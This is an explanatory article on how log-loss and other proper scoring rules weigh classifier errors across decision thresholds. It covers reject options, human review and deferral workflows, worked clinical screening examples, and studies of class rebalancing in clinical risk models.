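# Log-loss training and decision costs when people review a classifier's output

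## How people act on a classifier's score

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. It takes in measurements on a case, called features, such as the pixels of a chest X-ray or the repayment history on a loan application, and guesses the label, the category to which the case really belongs. Many practical questions, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or a borrower will default, have just two labels, positive and negative. For these, most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the case is positive.

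In medicine, lending and criminal justice, a person often decides how to act on a classifier's score. They can accept the output, override it or investigate the case further. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that legal requirements may even prohibit full automation. The quality of the final decisions depends on the score, how serious each kind of error is, and what the person does, but developers usually consider only the score when they train the classifier.

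### Training, log-loss and proper scoring rules

A developer trains a classifier on examples whose labels are already known. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function turns each score and its true label into a penalty, and training searches for the parameters with the lowest average penalty. The usual method, gradient descent, changes the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The choice of loss therefore affects both what the model learns from the features and the score it outputs. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole analysis on this point.

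The most common loss is log-loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. If a patient has pneumonia, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. The loss grows without limit as the score approaches zero. Log-loss treats both labels the same way, so a sick patient with a score of 0.1 and a healthy patient with a score of 0.9 each add 2.30 to the total, although the first mistake could kill someone and the second leads to an unnecessary appointment.

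Log-loss is a good choice for training because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the score equals the true probability. Suppose 30% of a large group of patients with identical model inputs are sick. If the model gives them all the score p, their average log-loss is −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p). This is 0.76 at p = 0.1, 0.69 at p = 0.5, and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.3. Some other sensible-looking losses are not proper scoring rules. For example, the absolute difference between score and label averages 0.3 + 0.4p in the same group, so a model trained on it would do best to give every patient a score of zero.

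Proper scoring rules come from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier looked in 1950 for a way to grade forecasters that they could not exploit by giving dishonest forecasts, and chose the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Good's logarithmic score followed in 1952, and McCarthy stated the general condition for a proper score in 1956. Brier's and Good's scores are both proper, and a model that can reach the true probabilities will do so under either, given enough data.

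### Calibration and misspecification

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the cases with a score near 0.8 should turn out positive, according to *Probability calibration* in the user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. Some types of model are miscalibrated in characteristic ways. Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, tend to push scores towards 0 or 1, while random forests, which average many decision trees, rarely produce scores close to either end.

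A tool that gave every patient the overall rate of the disease would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. Log-loss combines calibration and the ability to separate cases in one number, so a lower log-loss does not prove better calibration, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

A model can also have the wrong form. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a linear model, which can only draw a straight boundary between two classes, used where the true boundary is curved. Such a model is misspecified, and its probabilities will be off in some places even with more data or longer training. Overlap between the classes is a different problem. If 40% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray are sick and nothing in the image separates them from the rest, then 0.4 is the correct score, and the remaining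 uncertainty comes from the data. A developer can often fix misspecification with a more flexible model, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that this requires more computation and more data, and increases the risk of fitting noise.

The choice among proper scoring rules matters when a model is misspecified, because the training loss then determines where the model's errors fall. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data.

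### From costs to a decision threshold

Suppose the only options are to act (treat the patient, refuse the loan) or to leave the case alone. Acting on a negative case is a false alarm; leaving a positive case alone is a miss. With probability p that the case is positive, leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Acting is cheaper when the second product is smaller than the first, which rearranges to

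p > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The decision threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a missed case and the cost of a false alarm. In an example from Autor and colleagues, missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 0.01. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. Scikit-learn also uses 0.5 by default, which its documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as most likely not optimal for the task at hand.

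Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking classifiers by accuracy, the share of correct answers, also amounts to assuming that all errors cost the same. Yet when they surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences with the help of a language model, accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three.

The cost of an error can change from case to case, and the threshold changes with it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describes a bank that earns 2% on each legitimate card payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $100 payment only once it passes about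 15%. Most payments refused near these thresholds will be legitimate, but refusing them is still the better decision given the expected losses from fraud.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. A well-known German credit dataset comes with a cost of 5 for lending to a defaulter, 1 for turning away a good customer and zero otherwise. But refusing a loan moves no money, whoever the applicant is, so the 1 is forgone profit while the 5 is cash. The threshold for refusing a loan is still correct, at a one-sixth probability of default, but the lending policy's total cost can't be calculated properly from these figures.

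### Three workflows

The threshold formula describes cases where the score automatically determines the action. When a person decides how to act on the score, the way the work is arranged also matters. Three arrangements recur in the research.

Under full review, a person sees every case with its score and makes every decision. For example, a radiologist might read each film with a pneumonia score beside it. A decision against the system's recommendation is called an override. Since the person reviews every case anyway, the score is useful only if it improves the decisions.

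Under selective review, a person accepts the classifier's recommendation when the score looks decisive and otherwise works through the case themselves. Scores that lead to acceptance make up the accept region, and the rest make up the review region. Bansal and colleagues model this as a choice between accepting a recommendation and solving the task oneself.

Under routing, software decides some cases automatically and sends the rest to a person, an arrangement usually called deferral. In Hendrickx and colleagues' classification, the component that withholds a prediction may filter cases before they reach the classifier, use the classifier's own confidence, or form a single model with the classifier.

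Selective review and routing can send exactly the same cases to the same person, but the reviewer chooses the cutoff in selective review and the designer chooses it in routing. A designer who builds a routing rule knows, at least on paper, which cases will go to a person. A person who reviews selectively may use a cutoff the designer did not expect, and may change it from one day to the next. Routing also prevents people from overriding the system on the cases it handles itself.

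### A screening tool with a reader

In a simple example, a screening tool gives each patient a probability p of having some disease. A miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, so without review the threshold for flagging a patient is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If an expert reader who is always right can review cases at a cost of 0.3 each, there are three options for each patient. The patient can be cleared at an expected cost of 9p, flagged at an expected cost of 1 − p, or sent to the reader for 0.3.

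| Probability of disease | Clear | Flag | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.30 | Clear |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.40 | 3.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.65 | 5.85 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.80 | 7.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Flag |

Review has the lowest expected cost when 9p and 1 − p both exceed 0.3, which means p is between about 0.033 and 0.70. It saves the most, 0.6 per case, at the old threshold of 0.1. At 0.5, where the tool is least sure in the everyday sense, it saves only 0.2. If the reviewer's time cost more than 0.9 per case, review would never be the cheapest option.

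Treating the reader as perfect is a simplification that affects which cases should be reviewed. If the reader missed one sick patient in twenty, each review would carry an extra expected cost of 0.45p. The lower edge of the review range would rise only slightly, to 0.035, but the upper edge would fall from 0.70 to about 0.48, because flagging a likely case outright is safer than sending it to a reader who might miss it.

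Rules of this shape go back to Chow's work on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting a case, meaning declining to classify it. *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008) gives a version in which either error costs 1 and rejection costs d. The expected costs of the two labels and of rejection are then p, 1 − p and d, and the rule picks the option with the lowest. The range of p in which cases are rejected runs from d to 1 − d, and if d is above one half, rejection is never the best choice. The screening tool follows the same rule with unequal error costs.

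Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold and treats above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only between them.

### Errors that cross an edge

Review changes which errors in the score matter. Suppose a patient's true probability is 0.08 and the tool's score is 0.12. Without a reader, the tool flags the patient because the score is above 0.1. Flagging has an expected cost of 0.92, while clearing would have had an expected cost of 0.72. With a reader, the same error does no harm because both numbers lead to review. Much larger errors are also harmless if the true probability and the score are both inside the review region. For example, a patient with a true probability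 of 0.25 and a score of 0.55 still goes to the reader.

A more precise probability estimate also makes no difference to the decision deep in the accept region. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point for Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2. Once the probability is known to be above 0.8, learning whether it is above 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't change the decision.

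Small errors in the score do add cost when they cross an edge. If a patient's true probability is 0.05 but the score is 0.02, the tool clears someone who should have gone to the reader, at a cost of 0.45 instead of 0.30. If the true probability is 0.20, the same score leads to a cost of 1.80 instead of 0.30. Crossing the upper edge adds less. With a true probability of 0.60 and a score of 0.75, the tool flags the patient at a cost of 0.40, where review would have cost 0.30. Errors that send a clear-cut case to the reader can never waste more than the 0.30 for the reader's time. In this example, most of the danger is therefore at the lower edge, where the tool can clear patients who should have been reviewed.

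The theory of the reject option supports the same conclusion. Bartlett and Wegkamp report that how quickly a rule based on estimated probabilities approaches the best possible rule depends on the quality of the estimates and on how the true probabilities behave near the two edges of the reject region. In *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008) designed a loss that concentrates on estimating probabilities close to those edges.

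The lesson rests on two assumptions. The first is that the score does not affect the reader's verdict. If a displayed 0.55 sways the reader, errors inside the review region matter again. The second is that the review region's edges are fixed where Chow's reasoning puts them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that those edges no longer give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class.

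### The mismatch and five proposed remedies

Log-loss training does not use the costs of 9, 1 and 0.3 or the review region's edges at 0.033 and 0.70, because the penalty on a case depends only on its score and its label. Flores and colleagues explain that log-loss in effect averages over every threshold that anyone might use. This does no harm if the model reaches the true probabilities, which serve any threshold and any review region. But a misspecified model, or one with too little data, will make errors, and log-loss can favour a version that does better around 0.4, where the reader would have looked anyway, over one that does better around 0.03, where a mistake sends a sick patient home.

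Researchers have proposed five remedies:

- Ex post adjustment: train without costs, then apply them to the finished probabilities.
- Costs in the loss: train with a class-weighted loss, which multiplies log-loss by a larger constant for the class whose errors cost more, or with a tailored loss, a proper scoring rule that concentrates its weight around one decision threshold.
- Training for team utility: optimise the value of the final decisions less the cost of errors and of human effort, given what people accept and override.
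- Training for deferral: teach the system which cases to hand over, usually through a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for a true cost that resists direct optimisation.
- Correcting the displayed probabilities: adjust the numbers that people see, so that they can act on them sensibly.

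## How log-loss weighs errors near a decision threshold

### Two sick patients

Suppose the decision threshold is 0.5 and a patient has pneumonia. If training moves the patient's score from 0.49 to 0.51, log-loss falls by 0.04 and the decision changes from a miss to a correct treatment. If training moves another sick patient's score from 0.001 to 0.01, log-loss falls by 2.30, almost 60 times as much, but the tool misses that patient either way.

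The two changes lower squared error, the loss Brier proposed, by almost the same amount: 0.020 for the first and 0.018 for the second. Squared error and log-loss differ most on confident mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a negative case with a score of 0.99, which adds 0.98 to squared error and 4.6 to log-loss. Squared error never exceeds 1 for a single case, while log-loss has no upper limit.

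Raising the predicted probability of a positive case from 0.001 to 0.01 doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 0.5. But if a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.005, and the same change turns a miss into a correct treatment. Log-loss doesn't depend on the threshold in use, so it counts improvements that matter only at other thresholds.

### A sum over every threshold

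A result called the integral representation makes this exact. For a threshold c, with the two costs scaled to add up to 1, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, a false alarm costs 0.1 and a miss costs 0.9.

Now imagine one decision-maker for every threshold between 0 and 1, all using the same score q. If the case is positive, everyone with a threshold above q misses it. If the case is negative, everyone with a threshold below q raises a false alarm. Adding up their costs, with a weight ω(c) on the decision-maker at threshold c, gives

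loss for a positive case = ∫ (1 − c) ω(c) dc, from c = q to c = 1

loss for a negative case = ∫ c ω(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = q.

Subject to some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a sum of this kind. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, Savage in 1971 and, in its most general form, Schervish in 1989. Conversely, any non-negative weight function produces a proper scoring rule, as Reid and Williamson (2010) state in *Composite Binary Losses*.

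The weight function for log-loss is 1/(c(1 − c)). In the formula for a positive case, 1 − c cancels and leaves the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −log q. The formula for a negative case similarly gives −log(1 − q). Squared error weights every threshold equally.

The log-loss weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01. These weights explain the difference between the two sick patients. Moving a score from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the decision only at thresholds between those scores. That band is 0.02 wide, the weight there is about 4 and a miss costs about 0.5, so log-loss falls by about 0.02 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.04. The band from 0.001 to 0.01 is less than half as wide, but log-loss falls by much more across it because the weight ranges from about 1,000 to 101 and a miss costs almost 1.

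A loss that puts all its weight on the one threshold in use is still a proper scoring rule, but it only reflects which side of the threshold a score is on. With a threshold of 0.5, it treats 0.51 and 0.99 the same. It also gives gradient descent no direction to follow, because a small change in a score usually leaves the loss unchanged. Buja and colleagues call such losses unsuitable for estimation, so developers train on a loss that spreads its weight across thresholds.

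The same arithmetic applies to the screening tool with a perfect reader, where a miss costs 9, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.3. The tool has two thresholds, 0.033 between clearing and review and 0.70 between review and flagging. At the lower threshold, clearing a sick patient costs 8.7 more than review, and reviewing a healthy patient costs 0.3 more than clearing. These add up to a weight of 9. At the upper threshold, reviewing a sick patient costs 0.3 more than flagging, and flagging a healthy patient costs 0.7 more than review, so the weight is 1. All the weight in the tool's real costs is therefore at these two thresholds.

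Log-loss replaces the spikes with a smooth curve. The curve correctly gives more weight to the lower edge (31) than to the upper one (4.8), but it also puts weight on every threshold in between, where the patient goes to the reader regardless, and on thresholds close to 0 and 1 that the clinic will never use.

### Equal weight for each tenfold change in costs

Flores and colleagues show that log-loss puts uniform weight on decision thresholds measured in log-odds, whereas squared error puts uniform weight on the threshold c itself. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 0.5, −2.2 at 0.1 and −4.6 at 0.01. For a threshold c, the odds c/(1 − c) equal the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, so the log-odds of the threshold is the logarithm of this cost ratio.

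Log-loss gives equal total weight to three ranges of thresholds: those at which a miss costs 1 to 10 times, 10 to 100 times, and 100 to 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. Squared error gives these ranges about 41%, 8% and 0.9% of its total weight.

This can make log-loss a sensible choice for rare, harmful events. In screening for a dangerous disease, a threshold of 0.01 may be ordinary, yet squared error puts only 1% of its weight on thresholds below 0.01. Flores and colleagues note that log-loss is more sensitive to tail risks, which may be desirable when one kind of error is disproportionately harmful. They also propose scores that average over a limited range of plausible thresholds, though for evaluating models rather than training them.

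*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes one kind of decision for which log-loss is exactly the right cost. A gambler at even odds repeatedly splits all their money between an event and its opposite, in proportion to the probabilities q and 1 − q. With 100 in hand and q = 0.8, they end the round with 160 if the event happens and 40 if it doesn't. Over many rounds, any excess in log-loss equals the growth rate the gambler gives up. A gambler who puts nothing on an event that then happens loses everything, so an infinite penalty is appropriate.

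*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes an objection to the logarithmic score from the Nobel laureate Reinhard Selten. He argued that using the score implies a value judgement that small differences between small probabilities are very serious and that wrongly forecasting a probability of zero is "an unforgivable sin". He found this value judgement unacceptable.

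Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a slightly lower squared error than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Dublin forecasts had an average log-loss of 0.587, while the Korean average was infinite. A single forecast of 0 or 1 that turns out wrong is enough to make the average infinite.

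The claim that log-loss stresses extreme thresholds also depends on how the costs are scaled. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) uses a scale on which a miss costs 1/c and a false alarm costs 1/(1 − c). At a threshold of 0.01, a miss then costs 100 instead of 0.99. Because costs on this scale are larger at the extremes, less weight is needed there to produce the same loss, and the log-loss weight over log-odds becomes a bell-shaped curve centred on equal costs. A developer who wants to know whether log-loss neglects a particular threshold therefore has to specify the size of the costs there as well as their ratio.

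### Why the fitting weights peak at 0.5

A standard way to fit logistic regression gives the most weight to cases with scores near 0.5. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant to get the log-odds, and converts the log-odds to a score, q. The fitting method solves a series of weighted least-squares problems in which each case has a weight of q(1 − q). This weight is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.01, so a case at 0.5 has about 25 times the fitting weight of a case at 0.01, even though the weight function of log-loss is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5.

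Both statements are correct, because they measure errors in different units. The weight function applies to errors in the probability, and the fitting weight applies to errors in the log-odds. A small change in the log-odds changes the probability by q(1 − q) times as much. Buja and colleagues show that the fitting weight is the weight function multiplied by the square of this factor:

1/(q(1 − q)) × (q(1 − q))² = q(1 − q).

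| Score | Change in the score when the log-odds change by 0.1 | Log-loss weight on a squared error in probability | Log-loss weight on a squared error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 101 | 0.0099 |

For small errors, the expected excess log-loss is about half the squared error times a weight. If p is the true probability, the weight is 1/(p(1 − p)) for errors in probability and p(1 − p) for errors in log-odds. An error of 0.001 in the probability adds about 25 times as much log-loss when p is 0.01 as when p is 0.5. For an error of 0.1 in the log-odds, the added loss is about 25 times as large when p is 0.5 as when it is 0.01.

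The coefficients of a logistic regression are on the log-odds scale, so q(1 − q) measures how strongly a single case constrains them. A group's combined weight also depends on its size. Ten thousand patients with scores near 0.01 have a combined weight of about 99, while a hundred patients with scores near 0.5 have a combined weight of about 25. In data on a rare disease, the low-scoring majority can therefore dominate the fit even though each patient has little weight.

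These weights describe how strongly a case keeps the coefficients in place once its score is roughly right, not how strongly a badly wrong case moves them. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) gives the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds as (q − y) ω(q) q(1 − q), where y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. With log-loss, ω(q) q(1 − q) equals 1, so the slope is q − y. A sick patient with a score of 0.001 therefore pushes the log-odds up with a strength of 0.999, compared with 0.51 for a sick patient with a score of 0.49.

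With a constant weight of 1, as for squared error, the forces are 0.001 and 0.127. A confident mistake then has almost no influence on the next training step, so the model can get stuck with it. Log-loss avoids this problem. Buja and colleagues also show that log-loss is convex in the log-odds, so a logistic regression has no false minima where training could stop early. Squared error isn't convex in the log-odds. These are good reasons to train on log-loss, but they concern how easily training finds a solution, not the decision costs of errors.

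### The spiral example

The weight function affects decisions when a model can improve at one threshold only by getting worse at another. Hand and Vinciotti designed an example of this in 2003, and Buja and colleagues rebuilt it with 4,000 simulated points spread evenly over a square. The probability that a point is positive is its angle at the bottom-left corner, measured from the bottom edge, divided by 90 degrees, so it rises from 0 along the bottom edge to 1 along the left edge.

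The points with a probability of 0.3 lie on a straight line that leaves the corner at 27 degrees, and those with a probability of 0.5 lie on the diagonal, at 45 degrees. Every boundary between acting and not acting is therefore a straight line, which a linear model can represent. But a single logistic regression can only produce parallel boundaries, because changing the threshold changes the constant in the line's equation but not its slope. The true boundaries leave the corner at different angles, so no single linear model can match them all.

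When Buja and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with log-loss, the fitted 0.3 boundary was essentially parallel to the diagonal. They explain that swapping the two features has the same effect as swapping the labels, so the best compromise follows the 0.5 boundary. A loss with its weight concentrated around 0.3 produced a line close to the true 0.3 boundary.

With unlimited data, the fitted log-odds must by symmetry be a multiple of (height − distance from the left edge), and log-loss is lowest when the multiple is about 3.1, taking the sides of the square as 1. A point on the right edge at a height of 0.6 has a true probability of 0.34, but the model gives 0.22. A point near the corner, 0.2 from the left edge and at a height of 0.05, has a true probability of 0.16, but the model gives 0.39. The model's probabilities lead to no wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.3 they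 lead to the wrong decision for both points and for about 9% of the whole square.

Changing the cutoff after training does not solve the problem, because it shifts the decision boundary without rotating it. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, prove this for a similar example. In their data, the first feature becomes more spread out as the second one grows, and the correct boundaries for different thresholds again fan out from a point. The best linear model under log-loss ignores the second feature, so its boundary is vertical at every cutoff, while the correct boundary is vertical only at a threshold of 0.5.

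Buja and colleagues also show that using one model for every threshold can't give a lower weighted total cost than fitting a separate model to each threshold. They warn that the heavy weight log-loss puts on thresholds near 0 and 1 can lead to poor decisions at both ends.

Both examples are built to make the problem clear. A straight line is exactly the right boundary at each threshold, and a linear model fails only when it has to fit all the thresholds at once. Real data may not be this tidy, although Buja and colleagues found boundaries that weren't parallel in a well-known set of diabetes records. If a linear model can't draw the right boundary even at the one threshold that matters, changing the loss can reduce the boundary's error but not eliminate it.

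### When the mismatch disappears

The mismatch disappears if a model can represent the true probabilities and has ample data, because those probabilities lead to the best decision at every threshold. Finocchiaro and colleagues note that, with infinite data and unlimited model capacity, training with costs and training without them lead to equivalent decisions. Buja and colleagues call log-loss the efficient choice among proper scoring rules when the model is accurate, meaning that it gives the most precise estimates for a given number of cases.

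However, a model is unlikely to be perfectly specified. *Very Simple Classifier* (2016) quotes Hand and Vinciotti's view that "the model is hardly ever correct". The practical question is how much a wrong model worsens decisions, and how much of that harm comes from training with log-loss.

Sharma compared log-loss with squared error in a small simulation. He fitted linear logistic models to 1,500 artificial cases, 20 times over, and measured the extra cost of their decisions compared with decisions based on the true probabilities. He averaged this extra cost over each of three distributions of thresholds and reported the highest average. When the linear form was correct, the extra cost was 0.27 thousandths with log-loss and 0.32 with squared error, a gap no larger than the standard errors. When the true probabilities also contained a wave and an interaction between the features, the extra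 cost was 17.7 thousandths with log-loss and 17.0 with squared error.

In the second setting, the model trained on log-loss had the better log-loss on new cases, 0.493 against 0.500, but made slightly worse decisions. The choice of loss mattered far less than the form of the model. Using the wrong form raised the extra cost about 66-fold, and switching to squared error removed only about 4% of it. The three distributions of thresholds were broad, so the simulation doesn't measure what a developer could gain by targeting a single threshold. It also covers only two artificial datasets. Sharma says that an AI system helped with the mathematics and experiments, and that the paper should not be taken as independently verified or peer reviewed.

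### Scarce data and regularisation

Scarce data causes errors even in a correct model. Suppose 1,500 patients have identical inputs and a true risk of 1%. About 15 will be sick, and the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.26 percentage points. An estimate of 0.7% or 1.3% would not be unusual, and changing the loss function cannot determine whether these patients are above or below a threshold of 1%.

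Log-loss uses the available cases efficiently if the model has the right form, so a shortage of cases alone is no reason to abandon it. But developers with few cases usually have to choose a simpler model, which is more likely to be misspecified. If the model is misspecified, the choice of loss affects the decision thresholds at which it performs worse.

Regularisation has a similar effect. It adds a penalty for large coefficients to the loss so that the model doesn't fit noise. The penalty pulls scores towards the overall rate of positive cases. Suppose that 30% of patients are sick and the penalty halves each patient's distance from that rate in log-odds. A patient with a true probability of 0.05 then gets a score of 0.13. With a threshold of 0.1, the tool flags this patient when it should have cleared them. With a threshold of 0.3, the same penalty changes no decisions, because every patient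 stays on the correct side of the threshold.

A strongly penalised model can therefore behave like a misspecified one, even if its formula could represent the true probabilities. But this error is easier to repair than the one in the spiral. Uniform shrinkage keeps the patients in the right order, so moving the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.18 would restore every correct decision. In the spiral, the model gives a score of 0.39 to a point with a true probability of 0.16 and 0.22 to a point with a true probability of 0.34, so any cutoff that flags the second point also flags the first.

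## The case for training on log-loss and applying costs afterwards

Ex post adjustment is the simplest of the five remedies. The developer trains on ordinary log-loss, checks that the scores are calibrated, and applies the decision costs only when someone has to act on a score.

### One model for many thresholds

The main attraction is that one model can serve people whose costs differ. In the screening example with a perfect reader, if the cost of a review falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the lower edge of the review region moves from 0.033 to 0.022 and the upper edge from 0.70 to 0.80. The clinic only has to change those two numbers. A hospital with no reader can use the same scores with a single threshold of 0.1. If the developer had built the costs into training, each of these changes would require retraining the model or working out how to undo the old costs.

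A class-weighted loss can't represent this clinic's costs, because the ratio between its two weights sets a single threshold and the clinic has two.

Costs can also differ between patients. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) points out that clinical staff may choose a threshold to suit the healthcare system, what else they know about the patient, and the patient's own values. Two patients with the same score may then reasonably receive different treatment.

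### Elkan's argument

This advice goes back at least to Elkan in 2001. At the time, developers commonly made a classifier sensitive to costs by rebalancing, which means changing the proportions of positive and negative examples in the training data by deleting, duplicating or weighting cases. Elkan proved a formula for the correct amount of rebalancing. If a learning method uses a threshold of 0.5 and the right threshold is t, the developer should multiply the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 0.1 the factor is 1/9, so a training set with 9,000 healthy patients and 1,000 sick ones would keep only 1,000 of the healthy patients.

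Elkan then argued that rebalancing achieves little with the two kinds of learning method he examined, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. A Bayesian classifier builds a separate description of each class and combines the descriptions with the overall rate of positive cases. Removing healthy patients at random changes only that rate, and simple arithmetic can make the same change after training. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, choosing at each step the question that best separates the classes. Elkan proved that under one measure of separation the class proportions don't affect the choice of question, and he judged their effect under other measures to be small.

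Pruning, which cuts branches off a finished tree, was an exception. When one class is rare, the decision-tree program C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single node that assigns every case to the common class. Elkan preferred to leave the tree unpruned and smooth its probabilities. For naive Bayes classifiers, whose scores are too extreme but tend to rank cases correctly, he recommended finding a cutoff by experiment. His advice therefore doesn't depend on the raw scores being calibrated.

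The effect of changing the class proportions depends on the learning method. Elkan's argument doesn't cover logistic regression or neural networks. These fit all their parameters to both classes at once, so a change in the proportions can affect everything they learn.

### Rebalancing in clinical risk models

Medical researchers often rebalance their data because the disease they want to predict is rare. If 1% of patients are sick, a model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues attribute this problem to the use of accuracy as a measure and to the default threshold of 0.5, rather than to the data.

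They tested rebalancing on records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. They used 2,695 of the records to train logistic regressions to predict malignancy from the patient's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on it. They trained on the data as collected and on three versions with equal numbers of benign and malignant cases. One version left out some benign cases, one duplicated malignant cases, and one used SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones.

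Rebalancing didn't make the models any better at distinguishing malignant tumours from benign ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random malignant case scores higher than a random benign one, was between 0.79 and 0.80 throughout. But the scores became too high by 1.3 to 1.5 on the log-odds scale. A shift of about this size is expected, because the training data had 4.2 benign cases for each malignant one, and balancing them multiplies the odds by 4.2, which adds 1.4 to the log-odds. A woman with a true risk of 19% would get a score of about 50%.

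With the original data and a threshold of 0.5, the standard model flagged 31% of the malignant tumours and cleared 96% of the benign ones. Rebalancing the data changed these figures to around 70% and around 76%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, had much the same effect.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts correctly treated patients and subtracts unnecessary treatments, weighted by the cost ratio that the threshold implies. At thresholds of 0.3 or more, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better. This harm came from comparing inflated scores with thresholds meant for true probabilities. In simulations, the team removed nearly all the average inflation by re-estimating one constant in the model.

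*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and to more flexible models, including random forests, boosted trees and a neural network. AUC was 0.002 lower with duplication than with the original data, 0.004 lower with deletion and 0.01 lower with SMOTE, though the difference for deletion was not statistically significant. Squared error rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The paper also describes simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the scores of models trained on rebalanced data.

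Published findings differ. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites Welvaars and colleagues, who found that resampling sometimes increased apparent discrimination, but the models often predicted too many events. It also cites a scoping review that found mixed effects for both resampling and cost-sensitive learning.

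Neither van den Goorbergh's team nor Andersen's tested class weights, but including every sick patient nine times changes the training loss in the same way as giving each a weight of nine, so class weights probably cause a similar distortion. The studies are weaker evidence against putting costs into training. Both teams balanced the classes half and half, so the amount of rebalancing depended on how rare the disease was, not on what errors cost. AUC also combines performance at every threshold, so it can hide an improvement near the threshold a clinic uses.

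### How class weights distort the score

Autor and colleagues give a formula for the score that minimises class-weighted log-loss. If q is the probability that a case is positive, given what the model has learned, and the weights on positive and negative cases are w₁ and w₀, the best score is

s = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

With weights of 9 and 1, a true probability of 0.1 becomes a weighted score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5. The weights multiply the odds by nine, so a cutoff of 0.5 on the weighted score flags the same patients as a cutoff of 0.1 on the true probability. However, the weighted score can no longer be read as a probability, since a patient with a score of 0.9 has a true probability of only 0.5.

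Anyone who knows the weights can reverse the formula and recover q, so a model that learned the true probabilities perfectly would lead to the same decisions with or without the weights. The argument against class weights themselves, rather than against careless use of weighted scores, therefore has to be that the weights make the model learn less.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues argue for training on log-loss and applying costs afterwards. They divide a classifier's task into learning, which means finding features that distinguish the classes, and choosing, which means turning the resulting probability into an output. Class weights give the right incentives for choosing because they move the output in line with the costs, but they can weaken the incentives for learning.

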